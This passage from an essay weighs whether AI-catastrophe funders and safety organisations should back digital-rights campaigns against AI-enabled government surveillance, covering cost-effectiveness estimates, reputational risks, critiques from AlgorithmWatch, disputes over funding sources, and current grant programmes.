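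The calculation so far leaves out the people agencies are watching now. Suppose the law would also spare them harm worth 5,000 units. The campaign's two extra percentage points would then add 100 units (0.02 × 5,000), which would tie it with the research. But if avoiding entrenchment were worth 100 million units, the research would yield 20,000 units and the campaign 10,100, so the present harm would hardly affect the result.

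### Signatures, testimony and lawsuits

The letter appears to produce the most per dollar of any option in the table, but its listed cost leaves out any effect on the organisation's reputation. An organisation that did $20 million of work a year, all as productive per dollar as the research, would produce 4,000 units. If signing annoyed officials enough to make that work 0.1% less effective, the organisation would lose four units, eight times what the letter gained. It could gain as much if signing brought new allies who made its other work 0.1% more effective. An organisation deciding whether to sign should therefore give more weight to who will read the list of signatories than to staff time.

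A safety organisation could also make an unusual contribution through technical testimony, which would take few resources. Its researchers could explain to a committee or a court how little it costs to have a model read a million people's messages, how often the model names the wrong person, and what an audit would miss. One of the June letters on Section 702 already cited research of this kind. An expert can testify about what a system does without endorsing a bill, which lowers the political risk.

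Staff and lawsuits are a much larger commitment. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 and was still in court seven years later. A funder who withdrew halfway through such a case could leave a partner with legal bills and no judgment. Paying an experienced group would usually be quicker than hiring new lawyers. EFF received less than $0.8 million from foundations in 2023–24, so a $1 million grant would have more than doubled that part of its income.

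### Reasons for digital-rights groups to accept or refuse

Money is an obvious reason for digital-rights groups to accept catastrophic-risk organisations as partners. In 2026 the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered €2 million, in grants of up to €150,000, to organisations that want to challenge the technology industry's account of AI. The programme covers data centres, jobs and young people's lives, but does not single out surveillance. Funders worried about AI catastrophe can give one organisation more than ten times the programme's maximum grant.

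Digital-rights groups might also get into meetings to which they are not now invited. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, Kak complained that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She wanted people who represented the public to lead such discussions, not companies with a financial interest in the outcome. A safety organisation that officials already invite could ask them to invite a rights group too.

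AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the most thorough case for keeping a distance. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the group's objections to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and it funded much of the early work on AI safety. Longtermism, as the paper defines it, holds that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

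Loi and colleagues mainly object to the arithmetic by which even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any violation of rights today, because extinction would prevent the lives of a virtually infinite number of future people. The same thing happened above, when raising the value of avoiding entrenchment made the present harm almost negligible. They accept that work on present and future harms could help each other in theory, but argue that the two remain "structurally at odds" in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other". They also think the probabilities are less reliable than they appear, since they come from asking experts about something that has never happened.

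The objection is a good one against anyone who ranks causes in this way, but people don't have to be longtermists to fear a coup. A coup would harm people alive now, so a lawyer who cares only about them could still want to prevent it. AlgorithmWatch's paper even gives a reason to cooperate. It describes a route to collapse in which human-rights violations weaken democracy, a weaker democracy cannot coordinate, and society then fails to deal with threats to its existence. Loi and colleagues consider this route about as plausible as collapse caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals, though they acknowledge that parts of their argument need more research. If they are right, safety organisations should, by their own standards, have paid more attention to surveillance.

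The paper is less convincing when it says that longtermists choose risks that do not threaten companies' profits. FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence, which several of the richest AI companies are trying to build. That description better fits voluntary safety research inside those companies.

AlgorithmWatch also distrusts the funding behind AI safety research. Loi and colleagues, citing a 2023 blog post, say that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to the field. That figure is now out of date, since the funder committed more than that across all its causes in August 2026 alone. They add that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that the fellow changed the senator's mind.

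Much of this money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A group that has spent years fighting Facebook's collection of personal data may not want to depend on a fortune made from the company. Some safety researchers understand the suspicion. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson about coups, said in a survey quoted by Transformer that people would suspect something was wrong if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change.

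Some digital-rights groups take industry money too. Access Now accepts some, whereas FLI refuses it. A group's independence depends less on where its money comes from than on whether the donor can influence what it says and whether it could survive without the grant.

Kak's larger question is whom AI safety is meant to protect. She wanted future summits "to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power". A group that shares her view could work with FLI, whose declaration opposes AI monopolies. It would find it harder to join an organisation that criticised government surveillance but not the companies.

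### Charges of disguised funding

Conservatives have made a different accusation. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that Humans First, which presents itself as a nonpartisan movement of ordinary people, was created by effective altruists who want to censor AI. According to the article, two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First without advertising the connection. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier also says that Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, became a co-founder to make the group appeal to conservatives.

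If these facts are right, Humans First should have been more open about its origins, but they do not show that the movement is fake. The $12 million went to the founders' employer, and the article does not trace any of it to Humans First. The article also concedes that the worries of Bannon and Glenn Beck, who both signed FLI's declaration, may be genuine and come from their own religious and political beliefs. The censorship charge is the weakest part, because the article quotes no proposal from Humans First to suppress political opinions. The article also prints no response from the people it accuses. Humans First describes its aim as putting the future of AI "in the hands of everyday people". McCoy argues that safety advocates will lose to the industry's money unless they ally with workers and voters.

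The left is suspicious too. Transformer quotes a former Biden official saying that in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". A coalition against surveillance depends on support from both sides, so one partner's reputation could lose the others votes. Publishing the names of all donors would address the charge of secrecy, but might draw attention to how few there are. Leicht warns in *the flood* that political money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" raises suspicion and galvanises opponents. FLI depends almost entirely on one donor, so it would be an easy target even though it publishes its accounts.

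### What funders and career advisers recommend

Funders and advisers now treat power concentration as a serious problem, but few recommend joining existing surveillance campaigns. The charity 80,000 Hours placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. But it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because the field is young and clumsy efforts could backfire.

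For people well placed to start, 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to obey the law, auditing models for tampering, building AI tools that help people reason and coordinate, and developing policies that spread power over AI more widely. None of these is a campaign against surveillance, though the last could include one.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, named protection against AI-enabled mass surveillance as one of twelve priorities and expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. In September 2025, the only public round of funding 80,000 Hours could find on extreme power concentration was worth $4 million.

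Longview's conditions would exclude much of what digital-rights groups do. It wanted projects aimed at extreme power concentration through AI, not at related problems, and told applicants not to fixate on what AI could do in mid-2026. It refused partisan proposals. A model law on AI surveillance would fit, as would a rule requiring agencies to disclose what they buy from data brokers, but a city campaign against licence-plate cameras probably would not. Longview also asked for ways to keep the security benefits of AI surveillance without the abuse, which a group that wants a complete ban could not honestly offer.

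Coefficient Giving's call for work on AI governance similarly excludes projects without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Someone applying for money to fight Section 702 would have to show how a warrant rule reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is one of the two guesses the calculation depends on.

Forethought goes furthest towards an alliance. It recommends a nonpartisan coalition of safety advocates, civil-liberties groups, constitutional lawyers and national-security experts. It also wants Congress to let national-security whistleblowers speak to its members, and wants someone to track how agencies buy and use AI, partly through public-records requests. Forethought offered funding and advice to people interested in power concentration through its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026.

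Forethought admits that watchdogs and civil-liberties groups probably do some of this tracking already, and its main worry is how much difference the work would make. A safety organisation could ask those groups what they lack before hiring anyone.
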